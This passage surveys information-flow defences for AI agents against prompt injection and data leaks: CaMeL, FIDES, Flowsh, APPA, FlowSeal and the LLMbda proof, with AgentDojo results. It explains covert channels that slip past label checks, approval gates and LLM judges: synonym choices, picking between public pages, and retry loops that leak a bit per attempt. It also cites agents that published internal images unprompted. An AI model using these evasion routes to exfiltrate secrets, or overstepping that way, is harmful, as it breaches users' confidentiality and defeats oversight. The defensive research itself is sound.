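CaMeL, designed by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, separates its planning and reading models further. According to Girrens and Wang's *SPA* (2026), the planning model translates the user's request into a program before any tool runs, and the reading model can't change that program. Each value carries a record, called its capabilities, of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy for these records. For example, a payment tool could require the account number to come from a trusted source. Girrens and Wang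 point out that the protection depends on someone writing every policy correctly, and later work on a formal model called the LLMbda calculus found flaws in CaMeL's tracking.

These methods let an agent handle private and public work in one session, but they don't make private data publishable. On the help page, a summary of a secret bug report has the same label as the report, so the agent still can't post it without an exception.

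Sometimes the planner needs information from the hidden data. If Alex asks it to create a calendar entry for any meeting request in the inbox, its next step depends on whether there is one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, and record that restriction in the label. A policy may then accept the answer where it would reject free text, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information.

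This is a small exception written into the policy, but one bit can be enough to do harm, as with issue labels. The label also doesn't show how many answers were given. FIDES's rule for combining labels gives two yes-or-no answers the same "yes or no" label as one, although together they carry two bits. To stop a tampered planner from asking one question after another, the company would need to keep a running total, like the budget in Metere's monitor.

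### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks and 36 attack goals for injected instructions. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no label checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against an agent that hides untrusted data in variables. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent.

The checks also stopped legitimate work. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

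| Kind of task | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The checks lowered the basic agent's task completion rate by 42 percentage points, and FIDES recovered about eight of them. Its lead over the basic agent grew to 16 points with o1, a stronger reasoning model, partly because GPT-4o often confused the variables. A better model can't recover all of the loss, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what a defence against injection is supposed to prevent. Girrens and Wang found a similar loss with SPA, their own design. Information-flow control reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo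 to zero but also reduced completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%.

These results concern hijacked actions more than leaks. The FIDES experiment used variables to hide untrusted data but not confidential data, and Costa and colleagues left out the restricted answers because few tasks needed them. They also didn't measure how much an agent could reveal through its choice of permitted actions.

### Explicit secrecy

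Costa and colleagues show that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, which rules out copying a secret into public output. FIDES doesn't guarantee noninterference, a stronger property, so an agent could still reveal the secret through a choice that depends on it.

Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of the company's data that have the same public data but different secrets. Let g be the combined effect of one particular sequence of tool calls. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every sequence the agent might carry out,

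g(d₁) and g(d₂) contain the same public data.

The definition applies the same sequence to both states. A real agent may carry out one sequence if the secret is yes and another if it is no, so an observer can learn the secret by seeing which one it carries out. Noninterference would also rule this out.

Suppose two public web pages are stored in variables. The agent reads the private bug list, then posts the first page if there is an unfixed flaw and the second if there isn't. Both pages are public, so either passes the confidentiality check, and the receiver learns one bit. Paul's links relied on the same kind of gap. If the planner writes the text itself, it gets the label of the whole context and the check blocks it. The gap is therefore in which stored public items the agent chooses, and in the order and number of calls that use them.

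FIDES labels the decision to make a call, so a policy could check that label too. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. Girrens and Wang track such decisions in SPA. Their planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, in a small language whose branches and loops software can easily inspect. Steps that depend on a secret condition inherit that condition's label. But the planner can't revise the plan when a tool returns something unexpected. Neither FIDES nor SPA covers leaks through timing.

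### Approval as declassification

If Alex lets the agent send the reply to Marco, Alex declassifies it, which means information may reach someone whom the label excludes. Every help-page reply that draws on private files needs this kind of decision. Labels can show that a decision is needed and who would gain access, but not whether the release is sensible.

Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, introduced a condition for such releases. Declassification is robust if attackers can influence neither what the system releases nor whether it releases anything. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate this with a short program, which in simplified form reads:

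if x then y := declassify(z)

Here z is secret and y is public. An attacker who can change x controls whether the program reveals the secret, and one who can copy a different secret into z controls which secret it reveals. If attackers can do neither, the program still reveals a secret, but the declassification is robust, meaning that someone who interferes with the program learns no more than someone who only watches it. To enforce this, Myers and colleagues allow a program to declassify only trusted data, and only at a point whose execution attackers can't influence.

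An injected agent's proposal fails both requirements. Suppose a stranger's question on the help page contains a hidden instruction, and the agent reads the question and some private files before drafting a reply. The draft is untrusted data because the stranger's text helped shape it. The stranger also influences the request for approval, because without the question there would be no draft to approve. Even a reply to an honest question fails, because a customer who asks about exports instead of logins affects which private facts the agent looks up.

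The employee's approval can only partly fix this. Myers and colleagues describe a step called endorsement, in which a program explicitly treats untrusted data as trusted, and they call the resulting weaker property qualified robustness. An employee who approves a draft endorses it in this sense. If the draft names the affected version of the software, the employee can decide that the company is willing to publish that fact, no matter who prompted the agent to mention it. But if the draft also encodes a message in its choice of synonyms, the employee unknowingly endorses that message too.

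The company could meet the full condition by deciding what to release before any stranger is involved. Every Friday, for example, a program that reads no outside text could publish the affected versions for every bug the company has fixed. A separate agent with access only to published material could then answer questions freely. A stranger could influence its answers but not what the company had declassified. As with a fixed menu, the agent couldn't use a private fact that nobody had thought to publish.

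It also matters who approves a release. Zdancewic explains that if a release weakens someone's restrictions, that person must trust the decision to make it. In the email example, the software asks Alex, but the restriction comes from Priya's email. If Priya hasn't trusted Alex to decide who sees the figures, Alex's approval isn't enough. Similarly, an employee on the help page may be entitled to release the company's technical details but not another customer's name.

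Microsoft published a sample policy that applies robust declassification to messages in Teams, its workplace chat service. If the agent's context is trusted, the software allows the message, because an injected instruction can't have prompted the release. If the context is untrusted, the software still allows the message if everyone in the channel may read the content. Otherwise, it asks the user and lists the people who would gain access.

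But that rule allows any message from a trusted context, whatever it contains and whoever is in the channel, so it doesn't protect against an honest mistake or a tampered model. In the PixelLeak cases, agents published images of internal software without any hostile text telling them to. A rule of this form would have allowed the uploads if the private code had been labelled as trusted, as GitHub's server labels it. To prevent such leaks, a company has to check the list of readers in trusted contexts too, and someone then has to decide on more exceptions.

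### Fewer questions with Flowsh

The Copilot trial covers tools with predictable effects, such as posting a comment. Coding agents also run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), whose effects software often can't predict from their text. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) extends information-flow control to these commands by monitoring them as they run. The system records which files a command opens and which servers it contacts, and combines their labels. It holds back changes to files until the command has finished and the changes have passed the check. It checks each network request before sending it, because a sent request can't be undone.

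Kim and colleagues ran 17 office and programming tasks and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for command-line work, three times each with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. They compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe:

| System | Office and programming tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
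|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox with approver | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Flowsh with approver | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |
| Flowsh without approver | 58.8% | None | 61.8% | None |

Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals on the first set and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench. Without an approver, it blocked all 40 attacks that reached the model, even though Kim and colleagues let the attacker dictate everything the model wrote after that.

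Results differed widely between kinds of task, which the averages don't show. With only trusted data, the agent completed all 18 runs without asking anything. With a mixture of untrusted and confidential data, which is what the help-page agent reads, it completed only six of 27 runs without an approver. With one, it completed 21 of 27, at about 2.5 approvals per completed run. Flowsh therefore avoids the most questions in tasks that strangers can't influence, partly because it uses the same exception for trusted contexts as Microsoft's sample policy.

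The tests also used an ideal approver that rejected every action an attack had influenced and approved all the others, which no real employee could do. Kim and colleagues say nobody has yet verified whether showing people the labels and effects improves their decisions. Approval fatigue may be less of a problem, because in 39 of 45 attack runs the first question the approver received was about the attack itself.

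### Recovering from a block with APPA

APPA, built by Kravchenko and colleagues, helps an agent continue after a check has blocked it. A person, a rule or another model can approve one exact call without changing the labels or permitting later calls. A program the company trusts can remove sensitive details and give the cleaned version a less strict label. The agent can also read material in a branch, a copy of the conversation that starts with the same label. The branch takes on the stricter labels of what the agent reads there and can return an answer in a fixed form, such as a ticket number, a severity level and a component name. The software then discards the branch, so the rest of the material never enters the main conversation.

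APPA also checks the label a call would produce before allowing it. One tool in the tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step. A check based only on what the agent had already read would allow the call and detect the problem only after the email was sent.

No attack succeeded in 1,320 test runs with APPA, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks, depending on the model, the instructions and the benchmark. On 20 corporate scenarios, agents without enforcement completed 90% to 92.5% of the tasks, but 30% to 39.5% of the attacks succeeded. With APPA, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of the tasks. Completion fell to 35.0% without APPA's suggestions for getting past a block, and to 56.5% without branches. Most of the agent's usefulness therefore depended on ways around a block, each of which the company has to authorise in advance.

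Kravchenko and colleagues state that their guarantee is that every exception is authorised and logged, not general noninterference. They also acknowledge that a value from a fixed list is still a low-bandwidth channel. A hijacked branch could choose a severity level to convey a secret, and if company policy lets anyone read severity levels, the secret can leave with the level. The guarantee does not cover covert channels, including timing.

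### A language model that decides what may leave

Another way to reduce the number of questions is to let a language model answer them. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) does this in FlowSeal, a system for personal assistants. Ordinary software tracks which protected records the agent has read and intercepts every message it tries to send. If the recipient isn't authorised, a second model receives the relevant records and the proposed message and answers either "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". The second model isn't given the agent's conversation, so someone who misled the agent through that conversation can't mislead the second model the same way.

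Across eight sets of attempts to obtain private information, between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items leaked, and the assistant completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. When Shim and colleagues replaced the judge with one that always answered "BLOCKED", the assistant completed none of the harmless tasks. With one that always answered "SAFE", 24.9% of the items leaked in the one kind of attack they tried.

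They prove that no message derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the judge wrongly answers "SAFE". The proof covers whether the software consults the judge, but not whether the judge answers correctly. The judge missed leaks mainly when a message paraphrased a protected fact or embedded it in a longer sentence. It also blocked some harmless messages that only mentioned a protected record by name.

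The measured leak rates apply to an agent that someone persuades to share too much. Shim and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't leak on purpose, and they exclude prompt injection. If a hijacked agent encoded a secret in its choice among ordinary sentences, FlowSeal would still send the draft to the judge, because the agent had read the secret. But the judge would find no meaning shared between the draft and the protected records and would answer "SAFE", so the software would release a message that a strict label check would have stopped.

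## The LLMbda calculus: what a proof of noninterference covers

Neither FIDES nor APPA guarantees noninterference, the property that changing the secrets changes nothing an outsider can see. In 2026 three researchers in Britain and Sweden proved a version of it for agents that write and run their own code, and a computer checked the proof. Noninterference would prevent the company's help page from serving its purpose, which is to publish answers that depend on private files.

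### The two-run test

Goguen and Meseguer introduced noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), using the case of a computer shared by several groups of users. To test whether a secret group interferes with a public one, we delete the secret group's actions from a record of everything the users did and run the rest again. If the public group gets the same outputs both times, the secret group doesn't interfere with it. According to the research institute SRI, whose computer scientists developed the theory, it gave a formal basis to military systems that hold information at several levels of classification.

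For a single program, it is easier to change the secret data than to delete actions. Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, use a definition of this kind. Let M₁ and M₂ be two possible contents of the computer's memory, and c(M) the contents after program c has run. The program satisfies noninterference if, for every such pair,

M₁ and M₂ have the same public data ⇒ c(M₁) and c(M₂) have the same public data.

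The definition compares only pairs in which both runs finish.

For the help page, the test compares two copies of the company that are identical except that one has an unfixed security flaw in its private bug list. A stranger asks both the same question, and both agents make the same random choices. The agent fails if the two pages differ in any way.

An agent that never consults the bug list passes the noninterference test. A useful and honest agent fails when it tells a customer to avoid the faulty feature, even if the employee approved the advice, because the test compares only the pages. A tampered agent that signals the flaw through its choice of synonyms fails for the same reason, so the test can't distinguish disclosures the company wants from those it doesn't.

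Sabelfeld and Myers point out that much ordinary software violates noninterference too. A login screen does so because rejecting a guess reveals that the password is something else. A program that publishes a company's average salary does so because the average depends on what each employee earns.

### Release through a named intermediary

*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) considers a device that connects a secret network to a public one. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit, but the address bypasses it because the public network has to read the address. The designer wants to rule out any third route. Ordinary noninterference can't express this, because forbidding the secret side from influencing the public side would block every message, while allowing it would let the device send everything unencrypted.

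Rushby's solution, which uses a definition by Haigh and Young, is intransitive noninterference. In a transitive policy, if A may influence B and B may influence C, then A may also influence C. An intransitive policy can allow the first two and still forbid A to influence C directly. On the help page, the policy would be:

agent → reviewer, reviewer → public, but not agent → public

The test still deletes actions and compares outputs, but it keeps any agent action that comes before a reviewer action. Suppose the agent drafts a reply, the employee approves it, the agent drafts another, and a customer then opens the page. The test deletes only the second draft, so the page must look the same as if the agent had never written that draft. The first draft may influence the page in any way.

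An approval gate fits this model exactly. Rushby includes a "downgrader", a trusted intermediary that may pass top-secret information to people with lower clearance.

Rushby also proved that if a system enforces its access rules properly, the property is guaranteed when there is no place that the agent can write to and the public can read. Engineers can check this condition. The agents in the PixelLeak cases broke it because they could create public repositories. GitHub's workflows come closer to meeting it, since the agent's proposals go into a buffer that outsiders can't see, but outsiders can normally read the agent's completion message in a public repository.

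The property doesn't limit what an approved proposal carries. If an employee approves a reply that encodes a whole encryption key in its wording, the system still satisfies the policy. In the encryption example, Rushby notes that it is "a separate problem to specify what those components must do". The definition doesn't even require the reviewer to have seen what gets out. It requires only that the reviewer acted after the agent did, so approving one harmless reply permits everything the agent did earlier to influence the page. The condition on shared places is stricter because it allows only what the gate itself passes on to reach the public.

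The model also has no clock. It records the order of actions but not the minute at which a reply appears.

### Labels on conversations and generated code

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) returns to the stricter property. Its language, LLMbda, extends the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language built entirely from functions. An LLMbda program can send text to a language model, receive the answer and run it as code. It can also clear a conversation, or fork it by continuing in a copy that is later discarded.

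Every value has a label, and so does the conversation. If the help-page agent sends the private bug list to the model, the conversation becomes secret, and so does everything the model then produces, including the results of any code it writes. The agent can read the list in a fork to keep the main conversation public, but the answer it brings back is still secret. FIDES and CaMeL build a similar separation into their architecture, while in LLMbda each program specifies where to use it.

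LLMbda's labels also cover choices that depend on secrets. FIDES would let an agent post one of two public web pages depending on whether the company has an unfixed flaw. LLMbda labels the chosen page secret because a secret determined the choice. If the posting tool accepts only public text, its check stops the run.

Garby and colleagues had to adapt the two-run test to agents. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even if the secrets are the same. The test therefore compares the probabilities of the results. A run may also fail to finish, because it loops forever or a check stops it. As is usual in this field, the test allows a secret to affect whether the run finishes, but nothing else. The property is called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference.

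Take two starting states that differ only in their secrets. Let μ₀(q) and μ₁(q) be the probabilities that a run from each state finishes with the visible result q. The property requires that there be a function ω with

μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1.

In words, it must be possible to make the two sets of probabilities equal just by letting some unfinished runs finish. The smallest possible ω takes the larger of the two probabilities for each result, so it is enough to add those up. Suppose the agent has two replies:

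| Visible result | Without the flaw | With the flaw | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Restart the program" | 50% | 46% | 50% |
| "Install the update" | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| Total for finished runs | 98% | 96% | 100% |

The larger values add up to 100%, so these probabilities satisfy the definition. If the agent without the flaw gave the two replies 60% and 38% of the time, the larger values would add up to 110%. The two agents could not then be alike however the remaining runs finished, so the agent would not satisfy the definition.

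The definition limits how different the finished results can be. If d₀ and d₁ are the probabilities of not finishing, then

½ Σ |μ₀(q) − μ₁(q)| ≤ (d₀ + d₁) / 2.

The left side is the statistical distance. The difference between two numbers is twice the larger minus their sum, so the distance equals the total of the larger values minus the average probability of finishing. That total is at most 1, so the distance is at most the average probability of not finishing. In the example, the probabilities of not finishing are 2% and 4%, so the limit is 3%, which is also the actual distance.

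A receiver who can tell that no reply came learns more than this. Counting "no reply" as a third result raises the distance in the example to 4%. An extreme case is an agent that always finishes if there is no flaw and never finishes if there is one. It satisfies the definition, but anyone who notices that no reply came learns the whole secret. For programs that always finish, the definition requires the probabilities to be exactly equal.

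### What the theorem leaves out

Garby and colleagues proved that every LLMbda program has this property, whatever code the model writes while the program runs. They compare each real run with an artificial one that skips any computation as soon as it becomes secret and returns an empty value. The artificial run can't depend on the secret, and it produces each visible result at least as often as the real one, so its probabilities serve as ω for both runs.

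The proof and the software that runs the agents are both written in Lean, so the theorem is about the program itself. The proof doesn't cover the small component that contacts the language model over the network. It assumes that the model's answers follow fixed probabilities that depend only on the conversation so far, but not that the model is honest. Even a fully hijacked model can't get a secret into a public result if the tools label private data correctly and check what they publish.

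An LLMbda agent still sends its prompts, including secret ones, to the company that runs the model. The theorem doesn't count that company as an outsider, and it doesn't cover leaks through how long a run takes.

The theorem compares results at the end of a run, while a real agent may publish as it goes. Suppose an agent posts up to ten public replies one by one, and a check stops it at a point that depends on a secret. The number of replies can then reveal up to 3.5 bits of the secret. If the system instead holds all the replies until the end and discards them when the run fails, the receiver sees either the complete batch or nothing, which reveals at most one bit.

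The proof's most important omission for the help page is approval. LLMbda programs can relax a label with an instruction called endorse, but this changes only whether the system trusts the data, not who may read it. A second theorem shows that endorsing data can't expose secrets, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. By contrast, an employee who approves a reply drawn from private files declassifies it. Garby and colleagues point out that the same mathematics could support declassification if trust and secrecy swapped places. The second theorem would then protect trust, but would no longer guarantee secrecy.

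### CaMeL's two flaws

Garby and colleagues found two places where CaMeL's labels fail to track a secret. In their example, an injected instruction tells an agent managing a bank account to email an outsider if the balance is above a certain amount. CaMeL blocks the direct version because the decision to send depends on the balance. But it can miss an indirect version that, in simplified form, stores "rich" in a public variable, changes it to "not rich" if the balance is low, and sends the email if the variable still contains "rich".

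If the balance is high, the program skips the change. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only if the program changes it under the influence of a secret, so this one stays public and the email goes out. The unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues trace the problem to a 1974 paper by Fenton.

LLMbda has no variables that change, but its conversation does change, so the same trick could work there. To prevent this, LLMbda stops any run that would add to a public conversation while a secret controls what the program does. The run still leaks one bit, because it stops for one value of the secret and continues for the other, and the theorem allows for this leak.

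The second flaw lets an attacker collect such bits. CaMeL checks labels inside the software that runs the agent's plan, but an ordinary loop outside it starts a new attempt after an error. A secret can affect whether the check blocks an attempt, but the loop carries no label. Each attempt can therefore test something different about the secret and release one more bit. Ten attempts are enough to find a balance between 0 and 1,023 dollars, and 256 are enough for a 256-bit key. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes to the next attempt, but the model's input still shows that the last attempt failed.

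An approval gate has the same weakness if its decisions are visible. One approval or rejection can reveal one bit of information, and an agent that is allowed to try again can collect more. This can even expose secrets that the agent isn't allowed to read. Suppose only the legal department knows which component has the flaw, and it rejects any draft that mentions that component. An agent that sees the rejections can identify the component by drafting replies about several. It could then pass the answer on in a draft about something else that contains no text from a private file.

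To prevent this, the company can withhold the decisions from the agent, or treat them as private data and label everything the agent writes after seeing one as private too. Outsiders must also be unable to tell a rejection from an approval. The daily batch doesn't ensure this, because a standard reply replaces each rejected draft.

Garby and colleagues avoid the retry problem in their own agent, Randori, by having the model test its plan on invented data first. The model can correct the plan as often as necessary, up to a limit, and errors at this stage can't reveal a real secret. It then writes a final version, which the system runs once on the real data.

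### Two successes in 1,296 attacks

They tested Randori on the banking part of AgentDojo, which has 16 tasks, with nine attacks for each. They ran every combination three times on each of three models, and two of the 1,296 attacked runs succeeded for the attacker. They also ran CaMeL on two of the models, with its label checks on and off. The table shows results for those two models. CaMeL's totals are lower because some of its attacked runs didn't finish.

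| System | Tasks completed without attack, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed without attack, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 2 of 864 |
| Randori without endorsement | Not tested | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, checks on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 588 |

The low number of successful attacks is only weak evidence that the labels work, because CaMeL also resisted nearly all attacks with its checks turned off. Randori and CaMeL both write their plan before they read anything an attacker could have changed. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in such a plan. The other 47 are a better test of the labels, and both of Randori's failures were among them.

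In both failures, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori's plan endorsed whatever the file contained, so the payment passed the check. Without endorsement, the software blocked this attack, but the agent also completed fewer legitimate tasks. No label can show that a file contains the wrong payment request if the user has told the agent to follow the file.

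Randori completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with its checks on. Part of the difference may be because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and its tools are somewhat less strict. The comparison is also imprecise because it uses only 16 different tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Randori's 75% completion rate on GPT-5.2 extends about 19 percentage points either way.

These figures measure how often an injected instruction achieved the attacker's goal. AgentDojo doesn't test whether an agent can signal a secret through its choice of permitted payments, their order or their timing. The theorem is the evidence on leaks through a program's visible results, but neither it nor the benchmark provides evidence on leaks through timing.

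### Guarantees an approval gate can have

The company can choose among four kinds of guarantee. Three are versions of the two-run test that differ in which pairs of situations must look the same to outsiders. The fourth allows differences but limits how many there can be.

| Guarantee | What outsiders see | What it assumes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full noninterference | The same whenever the public data are the same | Nothing secret reaches the agent, or correct labels cover every value and choice | Any answer that needs private data; timing, unless the model includes it |
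| Release only through the reviewer | The same whatever the agent does after the reviewer's last action | Every route to the public passes through the gate | What, and how much, an approved proposal carries; timing |
| Release only of stated facts | The same whenever the public data and those facts are the same | Someone has specified the facts in advance, and nothing else gets out | Whether those facts are safe to publish; timing |
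| A numerical bound | At most N different things, so at most log₂ N bits | The count includes everything visible, over the whole period | Which bits get out; timing, unless the count includes it |

The simplest way to get full noninterference is to use two agents. One reads the private files and answers only employees who may see them, while the other reads only published material and drafts the public replies. The drafts then don't need to be checked for hidden secrets, because the public agent has no access to any. Its memory and its model's training data must also be free of the company's secrets. If the two agents share a machine, the private one could still leak information by slowing the public one down, so the replies should go out on a fixed schedule.

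Most approval systems aim for release only through the reviewer. This requires that the agent have no other way to send information out and that the published text match the approved text. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, supports the second requirement by tying each approval to one use, one recipient and the exact content. The paper states that the system doesn't establish noninterference or control what the recipient does afterwards.

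A stricter version compares only runs in which the reviewer released the same things, and requires everything else outsiders see to match. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents with long-term memory, uses this approach to state what untrusted content may influence. Applied to secrets, the same approach would rule out leaks that bypass the released text, but not messages hidden in that text.

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, ask whether an attacker could misuse a release mechanism to extract more than its owner intended. Delimited release, which Sabelfeld and Myers introduced, addresses this by stating exactly what the program may release. If e is the permitted fact, calculated from the contents of memory, the program must satisfy

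M₁ and M₂ have the same public data, and e(M₁) = e(M₂) ⇒ c(M₁) and c(M₂) have the same public data.

Suppose a company with two employees allows a program to publish their average salary. In one case they earn $2,000 and $3,000 a month, and in the other the salaries are reversed. The average is $2,500 both times, so to pass the test the program must publish the same thing in both cases. A program that overwrites the second salary with the first before averaging would publish $2,000 in one case and $3,000 in the other. It fails the test, although it uses the same formula as a program that averages the real salaries.

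Intransitive noninterference wouldn't necessarily catch this, because the figure leaves through the permitted intermediary. Delimited release also rejects a program that is allowed to check once whether a customer can afford an item but repeats the check with different prices until it finds the customer's balance. To enforce the property, Sabelfeld and Myers forbid a program from changing any variable that it will later use in a release. Their method also rejects some safe programs.

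The weekly list of affected versions on the help page satisfied robust declassification and would also satisfy delimited release. The agent sees only that list and other public material, so even a message hidden in the wording or timing of its replies could reveal only facts the company had decided to publish.

Under delimited release, the program may publish every fact on the list. The definition can't express a rule such as "either of these facts, but not both", or one that allows a release only under certain conditions. It also doesn't control where in a program the release happens, a restriction that Askarov and Sabelfeld's *Localized Delimited Release* adds. The larger problem on the help page is that the list, like a fixed menu, can't cover bugs that nobody foresaw.

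A numerical bound needs no such list and doesn't depend on the reviewer's judgement. Suppose the help page posts ten replies in a fixed order at five o'clock each day. The agent chooses each reply from a menu of 16, and a separate standard reply replaces any draft that is missing or rejected. Outsiders therefore see one of 17 possible replies to each question, so the page carries at most 10 × log₂ 17 bits a day, or about 40.9. Because the schedule is fixed, timing adds nothing to this total. The limit holds even if the agent is hostile and the employee approves everything.

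Garby and colleagues describe a similar limit for endorsement in LLMbda. A program may treat an untrusted value as trusted only if the value is on a fixed list of n items, which should limit an attacker's influence on the result to log₂ n bits. They haven't yet proved this formally. As with the restricted answers in FIDES, the company would also have to limit how often endorsement is used.
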